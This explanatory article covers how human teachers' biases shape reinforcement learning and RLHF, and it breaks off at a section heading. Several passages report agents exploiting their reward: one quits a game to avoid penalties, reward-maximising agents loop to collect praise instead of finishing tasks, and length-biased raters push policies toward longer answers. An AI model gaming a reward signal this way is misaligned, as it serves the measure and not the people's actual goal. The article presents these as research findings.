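# Human-centred reinforcement learning: how the preferences, biases and limits of human teachers shape what agents learn

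## How agents learn from people, and the ideal teacher they assume

Human-centred reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program learns how to behave from people's judgements. The program may control a simulated robot, play a video game or answer questions. People watch what it does, or read what it writes, and reward it, punish it, rate it or pick the better of two attempts. A learning algorithm adjusts the program so that later attempts earn better judgements. Anyone whose judgements are used this way is a teacher.

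The algorithms assume a teacher who has a fixed goal, sees all of the agent's behaviour and makes only random mistakes. Real teachers get tired, encourage beginners, contradict themselves and like to hear that they are right. Much of the research in the field is about how real teachers differ from the assumed one, and how those differences affect the trained agent.

### Agents, policies and rewards

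In reinforcement learning, the program that learns is called the agent. At each step it is in some state, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a thermostat that should hold a room at 70°F. The state is the current temperature, the actions are heater on and heater off, and the reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. At first the thermostat switches the heater on and off at random, and the temperature swings wildly. Over many trials it collects more reward when it heats a cold room than when it heats a warm one, so its policy shifts towards heating the room when it is cold.

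An action can pay off late, so the agent needs some way to trade reward now against reward later. The discount factor γ, a number from 0 to 1, does this. The agent tries to maximise

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the next reward, r₁ the one after it, and so on. Suppose an agent can have a reward of 1 now or a reward of 2 three steps later. At γ = 0.9 the later reward is worth 2 × 0.9³, about 1.46, and the agent waits. At γ = 0.5 it is worth 0.25 and the agent takes the 1. At γ = 0 only the next reward counts.

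An engineer can write the thermostat's reward in one line, but few tasks are that simple. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) gives household robots and cars in city traffic as examples where the reward function is hard to specify. A badly written reward is worse than a vague one, because the agent will exploit any difference between what the engineer wrote and meant. One agent in the survey quit a game early because staying in it brought negative rewards. People can often recognise good behaviour that they could not define, which is the main reason for involving them in training.

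### Live reward and comparisons

People supply the signal in two main ways. In the older one, a trainer watches the agent and rewards or punishes it as it acts, by pressing a button, moving a slider or speaking. This is evaluative feedback, which grades the agent's behaviour without showing the correct behaviour. *Reinforcement Learning With Human Advice* (Najar and Chetouani, 2021) distinguishes it from corrective feedback, which also tells the agent what it should have done, and from guidance, which concerns future actions.

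An algorithm can treat a trainer's numerical feedback as ordinary reward, which the agent tries to maximise in total over time, or as a judgement of the last action alone. TAMER, an influential system that Bradley Knox and Peter Stone introduced in 2009, uses the second approach. It fits a model that predicts how much reward the trainer would give for each action in each state, and the agent picks the action with the highest prediction, which amounts to setting γ to 0. A trainer's reaction lags the event by roughly 0.2 to 0.8 seconds, according to *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017), so when an agent acts quickly, TAMER spreads each signal over several recent actions.

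A large neural network may need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, too much for people to grade live. An alternative is to show an annotator two finished pieces of behaviour and ask which is better. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) made this work at scale. Contractors compared pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, of simulated robots and Atari games. They could prefer one clip, call the two equal, or decline to compare them, and a typical answer took three to five seconds. A network learned to predict the answers, and the agent trained on the predictions while more answers came in. The annotators judged less than 1% of the agent's experience. About an hour of their time was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip, a movement that is hard to specify with a hand-written reward.

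The name of the field comes from the live-reward tradition. MacGlashan and colleagues defined a "human-centered reinforcement-learning" problem as one in which a human trainer generates the rewards, instead of a fixed function that the agent is meant to maximise. *Cycle-of-Learning for Autonomous Systems from Human Interaction* (2018) used the same label, abbreviated HCRL, for training by positive and negative feedback. In 2019 Guangliang Li and colleagues published a survey under that title. Another survey, *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019), treated evaluative feedback and preferences as two separate kinds of guidance. The comparison tradition used other names, first preference-based reinforcement learning and then reinforcement learning from human feedback, and the boundaries are still loose. The adjective has since also been used to criticise existing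 research. *Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* argues that human-centric approaches are the key to success in this kind of learning and that the literature has not taken them seriously enough.

### RLHF in three steps

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the version that produced modern chatbots. The standard method comes from InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI built before ChatGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described the model in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They started from GPT-3, a language model that could continue a text but often ignored instructions, and hired about 40 contractors.

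The first step is imitation. Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to reproduce them, using about 13,000 prompts.

The second step uses human judgements to train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single score. The language model produced several answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and a contractor ranked between four and nine of them, which gave between six and 36 pairs per prompt. Training pushes the score of the preferred answer in each pair above the score of the rejected one.

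In the third step, the language model answered prompts from a further set of 31,000, the reward model scored each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm made high-scoring answers more likely. No contractor looked at these answers during training. Each episode is one prompt and one answer, so there is no later reward to discount, and implementations usually set γ to 1.

The reward model is only an imitation of the contractors' judgement, and it is least reliable on answers unlike those it has seen. The third step therefore includes a penalty for drifting away from the model of the first step. In symbols, training maximises

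average of r(x, y) − (1/η) × KL(π, π₀)

where r(x, y) is the score of answer y to prompt x, π is the policy in training, π₀ is the policy it started from, and KL is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. The quantity η is the optimisation pressure. The policy that solves this problem exactly multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(η r) and rescales. At η = 1 an answer that scores one point higher than another gains on it by a factor of 2.7; at η = 5 the factor is 148. So a small error in the scores can become a large change in behaviour if the pressure is high. (Many papers write the weight of the penalty as β, a letter that other work uses for the reliability of a teacher. The two are unrelated.)

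The method worked well. Contractors preferred answers from the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those from the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters.

By 2026, RLHF is one of several training stages. According to Lambert's account, updated through November 2026, developers first train a model on example answers, then tune it on preferences. They also use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether a mathematical answer is correct or a piece of code passes its tests. This method has taken a growing share of the computing power. It doesn't require human opinions, but it covers only tasks with checkable answers. Developers still use preferences to train for tone, helpfulness and judgement. The final training round for the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek R1 mixes checked problems with preference-trained reward models.

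Many teams now have another language model compare or score the outputs instead of people, because a large set of human comparisons costs hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. The leading developers do not disclose how they divide this work between human annotators and AI judges. Developers also collect judgements from chatbot users, through thumbs-up buttons and occasional requests to choose between two replies.

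### The Bradley–Terry model

To get from choices to scores, an algorithm needs an assumption about how scores produce choices. Almost all of them use the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. With a parameter β for the reliability of the teacher, it reads

P(A over B) = logistic(β(r(A) − r(B))), where logistic(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two options as the teacher values them, and the rationality parameter β measures how reliably the teacher picks the better one. When the rewards differ by 1, the teacher picks the better option 73% of the time at β = 1, 55% at β = 0.2 and 50% at β = 0. A wider gap makes the choice easier. When the rewards differ by 3, the teacher is right 95% of the time at β = 1 and about 65% at β = 0.2. Christiano and colleagues point out that chess ratings work on the same principle, with the difference between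 two players' ratings predicting how often one beats the other.

Fitting a reward model means using the formula to infer rewards from choices. If annotators prefer A to B in 73% of cases and β is 1, the difference in reward that best explains their choices is about 1. Errors are useful here because a teacher who never made any would reveal only the order of the options, not how much their rewards differ.

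The formula depends only on the difference in reward between the two options, so adding the same amount to both changes nothing. It multiplies that difference by β, so a careless teacher (β = 0.2) who faces a difference of 5 chooses with the same probabilities as a careful one (β = 1) who faces a difference of 1. An algorithm cannot distinguish the two teachers from their choices alone. Researchers usually fix β at 1 for everybody, which makes the scale of the estimated rewards depend on how careful the teacher is.

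Christiano and colleagues found that the plain formula underestimates human error. It implies that errors vanish as the gap between the options grows, but a distracted annotator can press the wrong key even when the answer is obvious. The researchers therefore assumed a 10% chance that the annotator answers at random, which caps the predicted agreement at 95%.

When the options are stretches of behaviour, r is usually the partial return, the sum of the rewards collected in the stretch. This adds the assumption that people judge a stretch by those rewards. A rival account assumes they judge by regret, which is how far the agent fell short of the best it could have done. The formula also applies beyond comparisons of pairs. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) describes a scheme by Hong Jun Jeon and colleagues that treats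 every form of feedback, from demonstrations to corrections, as a choice from a set of alternatives.

### The ideal teacher

Put together, these methods imply a particular sort of person. Not every algorithm needs every item, but the common ones need most of this list:

- The teacher has a stable goal, and the five-hundredth judgement follows the same standard as the first.
- The signal concerns past behaviour. "Good" is a grade for what the agent just did, and never encouragement or a hint about what to do next.
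- The teacher sees what matters for the judgement.
- Errors are random and independent of one another.
- The method of asking does not matter: ratings, rankings and choices all reveal the same underlying order.
- Judgements from different people can go into one pool, as if a single person had made them.

Hardly anyone in the field takes the ideal teacher literally. Lambert writes that human preferences drift constantly, yet reward modelling treats successive comparisons as independent. The contractors who trained InstructGPT had not written most of the prompts, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that a contractor might misread what a user wanted. They also say that their method fits the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and researchers, rather than to any broader notion of human values.

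The practical defence of the ideal teacher is that its mathematics is simple and that agents trained on its assumptions have learned to do backflips and hold conversations. A crude model of people can be good enough if its mistakes cancel out, which depends on the kind of mistake.

### Random error and systematic bias

Suppose a model gives two answers to a user's question. Answer A is short and correct. Answer B is longer and slightly worse, with a true reward 1 lower than A's. Annotators with β = 1 compare the two independently, and the majority decides.

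If their errors are random, each annotator picks the wrong answer 27% of the time. If they all also share a preference for length that adds 1.5 points to the longer answer, the gap they perceive is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, and each picks the wrong answer 62% of the time. The table shows the chance that the majority picks B.

| Number of annotators | Random error only | Random error plus a shared taste for length |
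| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 27% | 62% |
| 11 | 5% | 80% |
| 101 | practically 0% | over 99% |

Adding annotators leads to the right answer in the middle column, but in the last column it only increases confidence in the wrong one. The error in the last column is systematic bias, which leans in one direction, so more data does not average it away. A reward model trained on these annotators would fit their choices well and learn a gap of −0.5. The third step of RLHF would then push the policy towards longer answers.

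To skew what an agent learns from comparisons, a bias has to be shared among annotators and favour one option over the other. If half the annotators liked long answers and the other half disliked them just as strongly, most of the effect would cancel. An annotator who is generous to everything does no harm in a comparison, because the generosity raises both options equally. When a trainer gives reward live, there is no comparison to cancel the generosity, so it becomes part of the reward signal.

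Annotators who value accuracy but are biased towards length produce the same data as annotators who sincerely want longer answers, so their choices alone don't reveal the bias. To tell the two groups apart, a researcher needs information beyond the choices, such as an independent check of accuracy or a theory of how people err. Mathematicians have proved several limits on what any algorithm can recover without such information.

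### What psychologists already knew

Psychologists had documented people's systematic errors for decades before anyone trained a chatbot. Five of their ideas recur in the research on human teachers.

A framing effect occurs when a change in wording changes what people choose. In 1981 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. When they described the outcomes as lives saved, 72% chose the programme that would save 200 for certain over a gamble with the same average result. When they described the outcomes as deaths, only 22% chose the same programme, in which 400 people would die.

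Anchoring is the tendency of people's estimates to shift toward a number they have just seen, even an irrelevant one. Tversky and Kahneman reported in 1974 that people who saw a wheel of fortune stop at 10 gave a median estimate of 25% for the share of African countries in the United Nations, while those who saw it stop at 65 gave a median estimate of 45%.

Loss aversion means that people give a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. Tversky and Kahneman estimated in 1992 that the loss weighs a little over twice as much. People judge gains and losses against a reference point, so the same outcome can please or disappoint them depending on what they expected.

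Preference reversals are a particular problem for anyone who collects both ratings and comparisons. In 1971, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people two bets, one with a high chance of a modest prize and one with a low chance of a large prize. Many of them chose the safer bet but priced the riskier one higher when asked to put a price on each.

In the 1995 paper *The Construction of Preference*, Slovic concluded from results like these that people often construct a preference when asked, rather than reporting one they already had, and that the form of the question affects what they construct. If this is also true of annotators comparing two chatbot answers, the r in the Bradley–Terry formula partly reflects how the question was asked. However, these experiments used bets, prices and imaginary epidemics, and none involved a learning agent that changes in response to what the person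 says.

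## Experiments in which people train an agent with reward and punishment

When a person trains an agent live, the trainer's rewards change the agent's behaviour, which then affects what the trainer rewards next. *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, 2006) reported an experiment on this exchange that the researchers believed was the first of its kind. Most earlier systems had treated a person's reward like any other reward signal from the environment, and the researchers wanted to know whether people give rewards in a way that fits this treatment.

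### Sophie's Kitchen

Participants trained Sophie, a simulated robot in a video game, to bake a cake. The robot had to put flour and eggs in a bowl, stir them with a spoon, move the batter to a tray and put the tray in the oven. It could turn, pick things up, put them down and use one thing on another, and the kitchen had about 10,000 possible states. Some mistakes, such as putting the eggs in the oven, ended the attempt with a penalty.

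Sophie learned by Q-learning, a standard algorithm that stores a number, Q, for each action in each state. Q is an estimate of the total discounted reward that will follow the action. After every step the algorithm updates the number for the action just taken:

new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (reward + γ × highest Q in the next state)

The learning rate α sets how far a single experience moves the estimate. Sophie had an α of 0.3 and a discount factor γ of 0.75.

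Eighteen people took part and earned $5 to $10, depending on how well the robot, Sophie, baked on its own afterwards. They could send a reward between −1 and 1 at any time by dragging the mouse, and could click on an object to show that the reward was about it. The algorithm ignored the click, which the researchers had added only to see what people meant. The instructions described the rewards as feedback and said that participants could not tell Sophie what to do.

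All but one participant taught the robot the task, but many also tried to tell it what to do. If people had used the object messages as feedback, the messages would have concerned the object the robot had just used. For eight participants, fewer than half of the messages concerned that object. Fifteen of the 18 participants also rewarded an empty bowl or tray that was still on the shelf. The robot had not yet done anything good with the object, so the reward only makes sense as a hint to pick it up. The researchers called these rewards anticipatory. Q-learning credits them to whatever the robot did last, so if it has just put down a spoon it needed, a reward meant for the bowl reinforces putting the spoon down.

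The clickable objects may have encouraged this, since clicking on an object is like pointing at it. Some participants also said in interviews they did not understand what the object messages meant to the robot, and many stopped using the messages once they seemed to have no effect.

Participants were also generous. On average 69.8% of their rewards were positive, and most people leaned that way even in the first quarter of training, when the robot was still doing badly. Some told the interviewers that they thought it would learn better from positive feedback. Another possible reason is that Sophie did not visibly react to punishment, so people may have felt ignored and given up on it. The experiment could not separate these explanations. (Mostly positive reward can also distort the policy an agent learns, because collecting more reward may pay better than finishing the task.)

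The number of rewards per action rose over the first three quarters of training, although the researchers had expected people to give less feedback as they got used to the job. By the third quarter, many participants were giving about one reward for every action. A Q-learning agent shows little progress until it restarts after a failure, and then seems to improve all at once. Participants said that at some point they realised their feedback was working, so they gave more of it. This increase is unhelpful for the algorithm, which gains more from early rewards than from late ones. A software error cut four sessions short, so some analyses cover only 13 people. In other studies, trainers have rewarded less over time.

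### A separate channel for guidance

Thomaz and Breazeal (2006) addressed this by giving people a way to send hints, in a follow-up with the same main title, *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*. In the design Thomaz and colleagues had sketched, the left mouse button still sends feedback, while the right button directs the robot's attention to an object. If a hint arrives before the robot chooses its next action, the algorithm tries to pick an action that involves that object.

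A second group of users then trained the modified robot, and Thomaz and Breazeal reported significant improvements on several measures of learning. The MIT Media Lab's own summary, *Sophie's Kitchen*, also attributes faster and more effective learning to designs that use people's teaching habits.

Some improvement was to be expected, because a robot has less to discover by trial and error when people tell it which object to use next. The result shows that untrained people can give useful hints when they have a way to do so, but not how much damage the misread hints did in the original game.

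### The same action, judged differently

TAMER and several similar algorithms assume that an action in a given state always deserves the same grade. MacGlashan and colleagues tested this by asking workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green ones. They told each participant that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at this, and showed examples. A bad dog walked straight through the green squares, an alright dog made an unnecessarily long detour around them, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route.

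Participants graded every step on a slider from punishment (scolding, a mild electric shock) to reward (praise, treats), which the researchers coded from −50 to 50. In the first two rounds, the dog behaved as its label suggested. In the third, every dog took the detour, so all participants graded the same first step after seeing different behaviour in the earlier rounds.

| Dog's earlier behaviour | Mean grade | Median grade |
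| --- | --- | --- |
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

People praised the step when it was an improvement and punished it otherwise. The researchers call this policy-dependent feedback because it depends on the agent's current policy as well as on the action. Feedback for the bad dogs differed clearly from feedback for the other two groups, but the difference between the alright and good dogs could be due to chance. The labels and examples made the dog's history obvious, so the effect may be weaker when trainers have to work out the agent's level for themselves.

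MacGlashan and colleagues proposed that people's feedback resembles what reinforcement learning calls the advantage of an action:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and then following the current policy, and V(s) is the value of following the current policy from s. Suppose that at the start, Q is 2 for the first step of the bad route, 6 for the first step of the detour and 10 for the first step of the best route. If the dog nearly always takes the bad route, V is about 2, so the detour's advantage, Q − V, is about +4. If the dog nearly always takes the best route, V is about 10 and the detour's advantage is about −4.

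This explains the signs of the average grades for bad and good dogs, but not the average for alright dogs. An alright dog always takes the detour, so it gains and loses nothing by taking it again, and the advantage is 0. Yet alright dogs got an average of −18.3, the lowest of the three. Participants seem to have compared the dog with a fixed standard as well as with its own past behaviour.

### How COACH learns from such feedback

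The same researchers built an algorithm around the advantage idea, Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans, or COACH. In an ordinary actor-critic algorithm, one component (the actor) chooses actions, and another (the critic) estimates after each step how much better or worse things went than expected. That estimate equals the advantage on average, and the actor uses it to adjust the policy. COACH drops the critic and uses the trainer's feedback instead. The version for live training repeats five steps:

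1. The agent chooses an action according to the probabilities in its policy.
2. The algorithm looks back d steps, to the action that the trainer is probably reacting to now.
3. It calculates how the policy's parameters θ would have to change to make that action more likely. It divides the result by the action's probability, so that common actions do not get extra weight just for being common.
4. It adds this change to a running total, e, after multiplying the old total by a number λ below 1. Recent actions therefore count for more than old ones.
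5. It updates the policy by the rule θ ← θ + α × f × e, where f is the feedback. Praise makes the recent actions more likely and punishment makes them less likely. Silence changes nothing.

A trainer who stops praising an agent once it has learned a behaviour does no harm, because COACH treats a lack of feedback as a signal to carry on. MacGlashan and colleagues showed that the method converges to a local optimum, a policy that no small change would improve, as long as the feedback equals the advantage. But a real trainer can't see the agent's action probabilities and has to guess them from its behaviour.

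They tried COACH on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera that chose an action every 33 milliseconds. The trainer used a game controller to send −1, +1 or +4. For −1 and +1, λ was 0.95, so an action lost about four fifths of its credit within a second. For +4, λ was 0.9999, so an action kept half its credit for nearly four minutes. The slower decay let the trainer use a technique from animal training. The trainer taught the robot to follow a pink ball, used the ball to lead it to a cylinder, and then gave a +4 that reinforced the whole trip. Afterwards the robot went to the cylinder without the ball.

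With COACH, the robot learned all five behaviours that the researchers tried, each in under two minutes. With TAMER, it learned the three simple ones but failed at the two that combined several lessons. It could not learn to go back and forth between the ball and the cylinder because training with the cylinder made it forget some of what it had learned about the ball. It could not learn the trip to the cylinder because TAMER cannot apply one reward to a long stretch of past behaviour. In a separate demonstration of the forgetting, the trainer gave many quick rewards for staying still near the ball, and later a single reward for the same thing. The single reward lowered TAMER's estimate of the value of staying, and the robot drove off. With COACH, any reward for staying makes staying more likely.

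The only trainer was a co-author, who deliberately used the strategies COACH was built for. The demonstration shows that the algorithm works on a physical robot with a skilled trainer, but not how well an untrained person would do.

### Reward as a message

A parent who gives a two-year-old candy for using the toilet could mean it as an incentive to do it again for more candy, or as a message that it was the right thing to do. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019), Ho, Cushman and colleagues looked for a task in which these two intentions would lead people to give different rewards.

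One study used a garden of nine tiles, in which a virtual dog starts in one corner and should follow a path to the house in the opposite corner, staying out of the flowerbeds. A trainer who uses reward as a message will praise each correct step along the path, and a dog that interprets praise this way will reach the house. But a dog that maximises reward can walk back and collect the same praise indefinitely. The researchers call such a loop a positive reward cycle. A trainer who thinks of reward as an incentive should avoid creating one, for instance by rewarding only the arrival.

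In the first experiment, 39 people graded 24 single moves, each by a different dog, on a scale from a shock (−1) to treats (+1). Thirty-six created at least one positive reward cycle, a loop of moves whose rewards add up to more than zero. Participants had also said whether a dog would accept, for example, two scoldings in return for three words of praise, so the researchers could check some of the loops against people's own idea of what dogs want. A six-step loop that went up the path and back through the flowerbeds earned an average of 1.20.

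The loops arose because participants rewarded steps along the way, not because they were generous overall. Unlike Sophie's trainers, they used reward and punishment equally, with an average grade of −0.03. The wording of the scale made little difference. In a repeat with 80 people, loops appeared for 36 of the 40 who had a physical scale (shock, tap, rub, biscuit) and 35 of the 40 who had only scolding and praise.

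The pattern was weaker when people had seen more days of perfect behaviour. When 37 people trained one dog that improved over several game days, the six-step loop still earned 0.67 after two perfect days. When another 41 people watched seven perfect days, it earned 0.19, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The second group still rewarded the correct steps, but gave less reward for them. Trainers reduce reward once a behaviour has been learned, as MacGlashan and colleagues would predict, but too slowly for a learner that tries to maximise reward.

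The most direct test used virtual dogs controlled by learning algorithms. In each of three versions, 180 people trained one of six algorithms for ten game days. Four of the algorithms maximised reward, and the other two treated each reward or punishment as evidence about which behaviour the trainer wanted. All six learned to stay on the path. Participants could reliably get the two that interpreted feedback as evidence into the house, but the reward-maximisers tended to walk up and down collecting praise. A simulated trainer that rewarded only the arrival and punished wrong moves taught all six to reach the house, so the reward-maximisers were capable of learning the task.

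Participants did not cut their rewards when a dog exploited them. In one version, they gave slightly more reward to dogs that could plan ahead, which were the best at exploiting them. The result was similar when the experiment replaced the dog with a four-year-old boy called Alex, whom participants had to keep off a white carpet.

Evidence from outside machine learning supports the same conclusion. *Punishment* reports two experiments on whether punishment works as an incentive or as communication. Participants expected a punishment that sends a message but causes the offender no loss to be as effective as one that causes a loss, and in some situations they preferred the punishment without a loss.

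Yet in the first garden experiment, only 15 of the 39 people graded moves the way the message account predicts. Another 16 graded each move by the tile it landed on. They rewarded any step onto the path, even one in the wrong direction, and punished steps into the flowerbeds. Neither account predicted this. Ho and colleagues suggest that these people were teaching "stay on the path" first and meant to teach the rest later. Most of them had mentioned the house when describing the goal, so they hadn't misunderstood the task.

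### The learner that people teach best

Trainers may not have a far-sighted reward-maximiser in mind. To investigate what sort of learner they do imagine, Chuang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners*, looked for the learner that people teach most successfully. Machine teaching is the study of how to teach a given algorithm in as few steps as possible.

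Their task had four tiles in a row, with a door at the right-hand end. The dog started on the tile next to the door, and participants had to teach it to head for the door from every tile. A dog that goes straight to the door never visits the other tiles, so the trainer has to teach it to move away from the door first and then teach it to go back. The researchers recruited 791 people and kept 749. Each trained three dogs, with up to 40 steps per dog, and saw a display of the dog's preferences. Half could also preview how a reward would change those preferences.

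Chuang and colleagues proved that a perfect teacher who knows how the learner works can teach every Q-learner in this family equally fast, in 11 steps on average. Any difference in how well people taught these learners would therefore come from people's assumptions. The table shows how often people succeeded.

| Learner | Success without preview | Success with preview |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Q-learner, γ = 0 | 47.4% | 51.3% |
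| Q-learner, γ = 0.1 | 46.5% | 47.1% |
| Q-learner, γ = 0.45 | 35.2% | 36.9% |
| Q-learner, γ = 0.9 | 24.6% | 21.9% |
| Adds up past rewards for each action | 33.3% | 30.1% |
| Averages past rewards for each action | 26.3% | 26.7% |

People did best with a learner that maximizes only the next reward, a simplification TAMER also makes. Even then they failed about half the time, and when they succeeded, they needed roughly twice as many steps as a perfect teacher.

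The last two learners also ignore the future, so γ can't explain why people did worse with them. They differ from the Q-learner with γ = 0 in how they treat old feedback. All four Q-learners had a learning rate of 0.9, so new feedback almost entirely replaces old feedback. Suppose a trainer punishes a dog three times with −1 for going right, then rewards it once with +1 for the same move. The Q-learner with γ = 0 then values the move at 0.80, while the learner that adds up rewards values it at −2 and the one that averages them values it at −0.5. Only the Q-learner responds immediately when the trainer starts rewarding a move they used to punish.

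The researchers concluded that people assume a predictable student whom they can steer from one moment to the next. The evidence for γ is fairly direct, but the evidence for the learning rate is weaker because they did not try Q-learners with other rates. The proof also allows the perfect teacher to give rewards of any size, while the participants' slider only ran from −1 to 1. Some learners may be harder to control with small rewards, whatever the trainer believes about them.

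These results also make it harder to tell whether people use reward as a message. Chuang and colleagues showed that the basic message-reading learner in the garden experiments is mathematically equivalent to the learner that adds up past rewards for each action and ignores the future. A person who sends messages and a person who scores each move for a dog that ignores the future can therefore produce the same rewards, including the same loops. The garden experiments rule out trainers who design incentives for a learner that looks ahead, but they can't show that the remaining trainers are communicating.

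Better evidence that trainers use reward and punishment to communicate comes from feedback they would not give if they were only scoring the agent's last action against a fixed standard. People training the robot Sophie rewarded a bowl it had not touched. MacGlashan's participants praised a step by one dog and punished the same step by another.

The samples are large enough to establish that these habits are common. If the 39 people in the garden experiment were a random draw, about 79% to 98% of the population would create reward cycles. For anticipatory reward in Sophie's Kitchen, the range is 59% to 96%. Such numbers are of little use for estimating how often each habit occurs, or how many trainers send messages and how many grade tiles. The simplicity of the tasks is a bigger limitation. The trainer knew the right answer from the start, could see everything the agent did, and finished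 within one sitting. A person training a household robot may not know the best way to load a dishwasher, and would have weeks to notice that praise was having the wrong effect. People may also apply habits learned from pets when they train virtual dogs, although the version with the boy makes this less likely to be the full explanation.

### When people know that an AI is learning from them

In all these experiments the participants knew that they were teaching. Developers also train AI systems on ordinary behaviour, and may assume that people would behave the same way if no AI were learning from them. *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023) tested this assumption with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split $10 and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, neither gets anything. Accepting any offer above zero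 therefore earns more than refusing it, but people often refuse low offers they consider unfair.

In the first experiment, 213 people each responded to 24 offers of $1 to $6. The researchers told about half of them that their choices would train an AI they would face in a later session. This group refused more unfair offers, defined as $3 or less, than the control group. They may have been trying to get better offers for themselves later, so a second experiment with more than 300 people added a group whose AI would face only other participants. That group also refused more unfair offers than the control group, and about as many as people training an AI they would face themselves.

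Participants who turned down $3 gave up at most 15 cents, because the bonus was 5% of the earnings from one randomly chosen round. The training groups, unlike the control group, also saw a webcam icon in every round, so a feeling of being watched could account for some of the difference.

*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) extended the work to five studies. Each had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, an account by the researchers' university, WashU. Participants kept up their changed behaviour even when it no longer served any training, which Kool, a cognitive scientist, described as habit formation. The researchers had not asked participants about their motives, and Kool warned in WashU's account that "they may not really be thinking about the future consequences".

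*Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025) followed up on that doubt in three experiments. This time the AI would learn how to respond to proposals that the participants, or other people, would make later. Someone who thought ahead about money would accept low offers, earning a little now and teaching the AI to accept low offers too. Participants refused the unfair offers anyway. The researchers take this to mean that people rely more on intuition than on calculation when they train an AI, but a deliberate wish for a fair AI could lead to the same refusals. Either way, an AI trained on these choices would learn a stricter standard of fairness than people apply when they don't think an AI is learning from them.

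## How mostly positive reward changes what the agent learns

The people who trained the robot Sophie gave more praise than punishment, but whether this habit does any harm depends on how the algorithm uses the praise. In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2014) used six experiments to study reward positivity, the extent to which a trainer gives more positive than negative reward. They examined how it interacts with two design choices: how far ahead the agent looks, and whether reaching the goal ends the task.

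They first checked the records of 46 people from earlier studies, 27 who had trained an agent to play Tetris and 19 who had trained one to drive a simulated car up a hill. Forty-five had given more positive than negative reward in total, and one had given equal amounts of each. Even the eight Tetris trainers whose agents could not clear ten lines a game gave mostly positive reward.

### TAMER and its short view

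All 46 had trained agents that used TAMER, which predicts the trainer's reward for each action and picks the action with the highest prediction. The algorithm in Knox and Stone's later experiments divided each delayed reward among recent actions by assuming a delay of 0.15 to 0.4 seconds. If a trainer pressed the reward key 0.3 seconds after the agent began a new action, 40% of the reward went to the previous action and 60% to the new one. The algorithm then added up each action's shares and fitted its model to the totals. It gave recent examples more weight because a trainer's standards might shift during a session.

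TAMER uses a discount factor (γ) of 0, so it considers only immediate reward. Other systems that learned from human reward used 0.7, 0.75 or 0.9. When engineers write the reward themselves, they rarely use a value below 0.9. One system for controlling a prosthetic arm learned from human reward with a discount factor of 0.99, but its time steps lasted only 5 milliseconds. A reward one second away was therefore 200 steps away and counted for 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13% of its full value. Knox and Stone, who got some of these discount factors by emailing the researchers, believe nobody had noticed the pattern of low values before.

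### Positive circuits

Suppose a trainer gives +1 for every step towards the goal and −0.5 for every step away, and the task ends at the goal. An agent one step from the goal can finish and collect 1. It can also step back, step forward and repeat this forever, which is worth

−0.5 + γ − 0.5γ² + γ³ − … = (γ − 0.5)/(1 − γ²)

This comes to 0.57 at γ = 0.75, so the agent finishes, but 2.11 at γ = 0.9, so it never finishes. The agent's behaviour changes at a γ of about 0.82.

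Knox and Stone call a loop whose rewards add up to a positive total a positive circuit, which is the same thing as the positive reward cycle in the garden experiments. A large enough reward for arriving can outweigh the loop, but at γ = 0.99 the loop is worth 24.6, so a trainer whose key gives +1 per press would have to press it 25 times. At γ = 1 the loop's total grows without limit, so no reward for arriving is large enough.

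Harsher punishment also solves the problem. If a step away from the goal earns a reward of −1, the loop is worth −1/(1 + γ), which is negative for every γ below 1, so the agent goes to the goal. Researchers had run into such loops in the 1990s with rewards they wrote themselves, but Knox and Stone were, as far as they knew, the first to connect the loops with human trainers.

Their first experiment reused the reward models of the 19 people who had trained the car, which has to rock back and forth between two hills to gain enough speed to reach the top of one. The researchers kept each model fixed and trained new agents on it at 15 discount factors (γ) from 0 to 1, ending each attempt after 400 steps at most. All 19 models produced the worst possible performance at γ = 1, and 18 did at γ = 0.99. Yet with every model, the agent earned more predicted reward per attempt at γ = 1 than at γ = 0.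 The five agents that the researchers watched at γ = 1 were all going round in circuits. However, the trainers had worked with short-sighted agents and might have rewarded a far-sighted one differently.

### Training a far-sighted agent live

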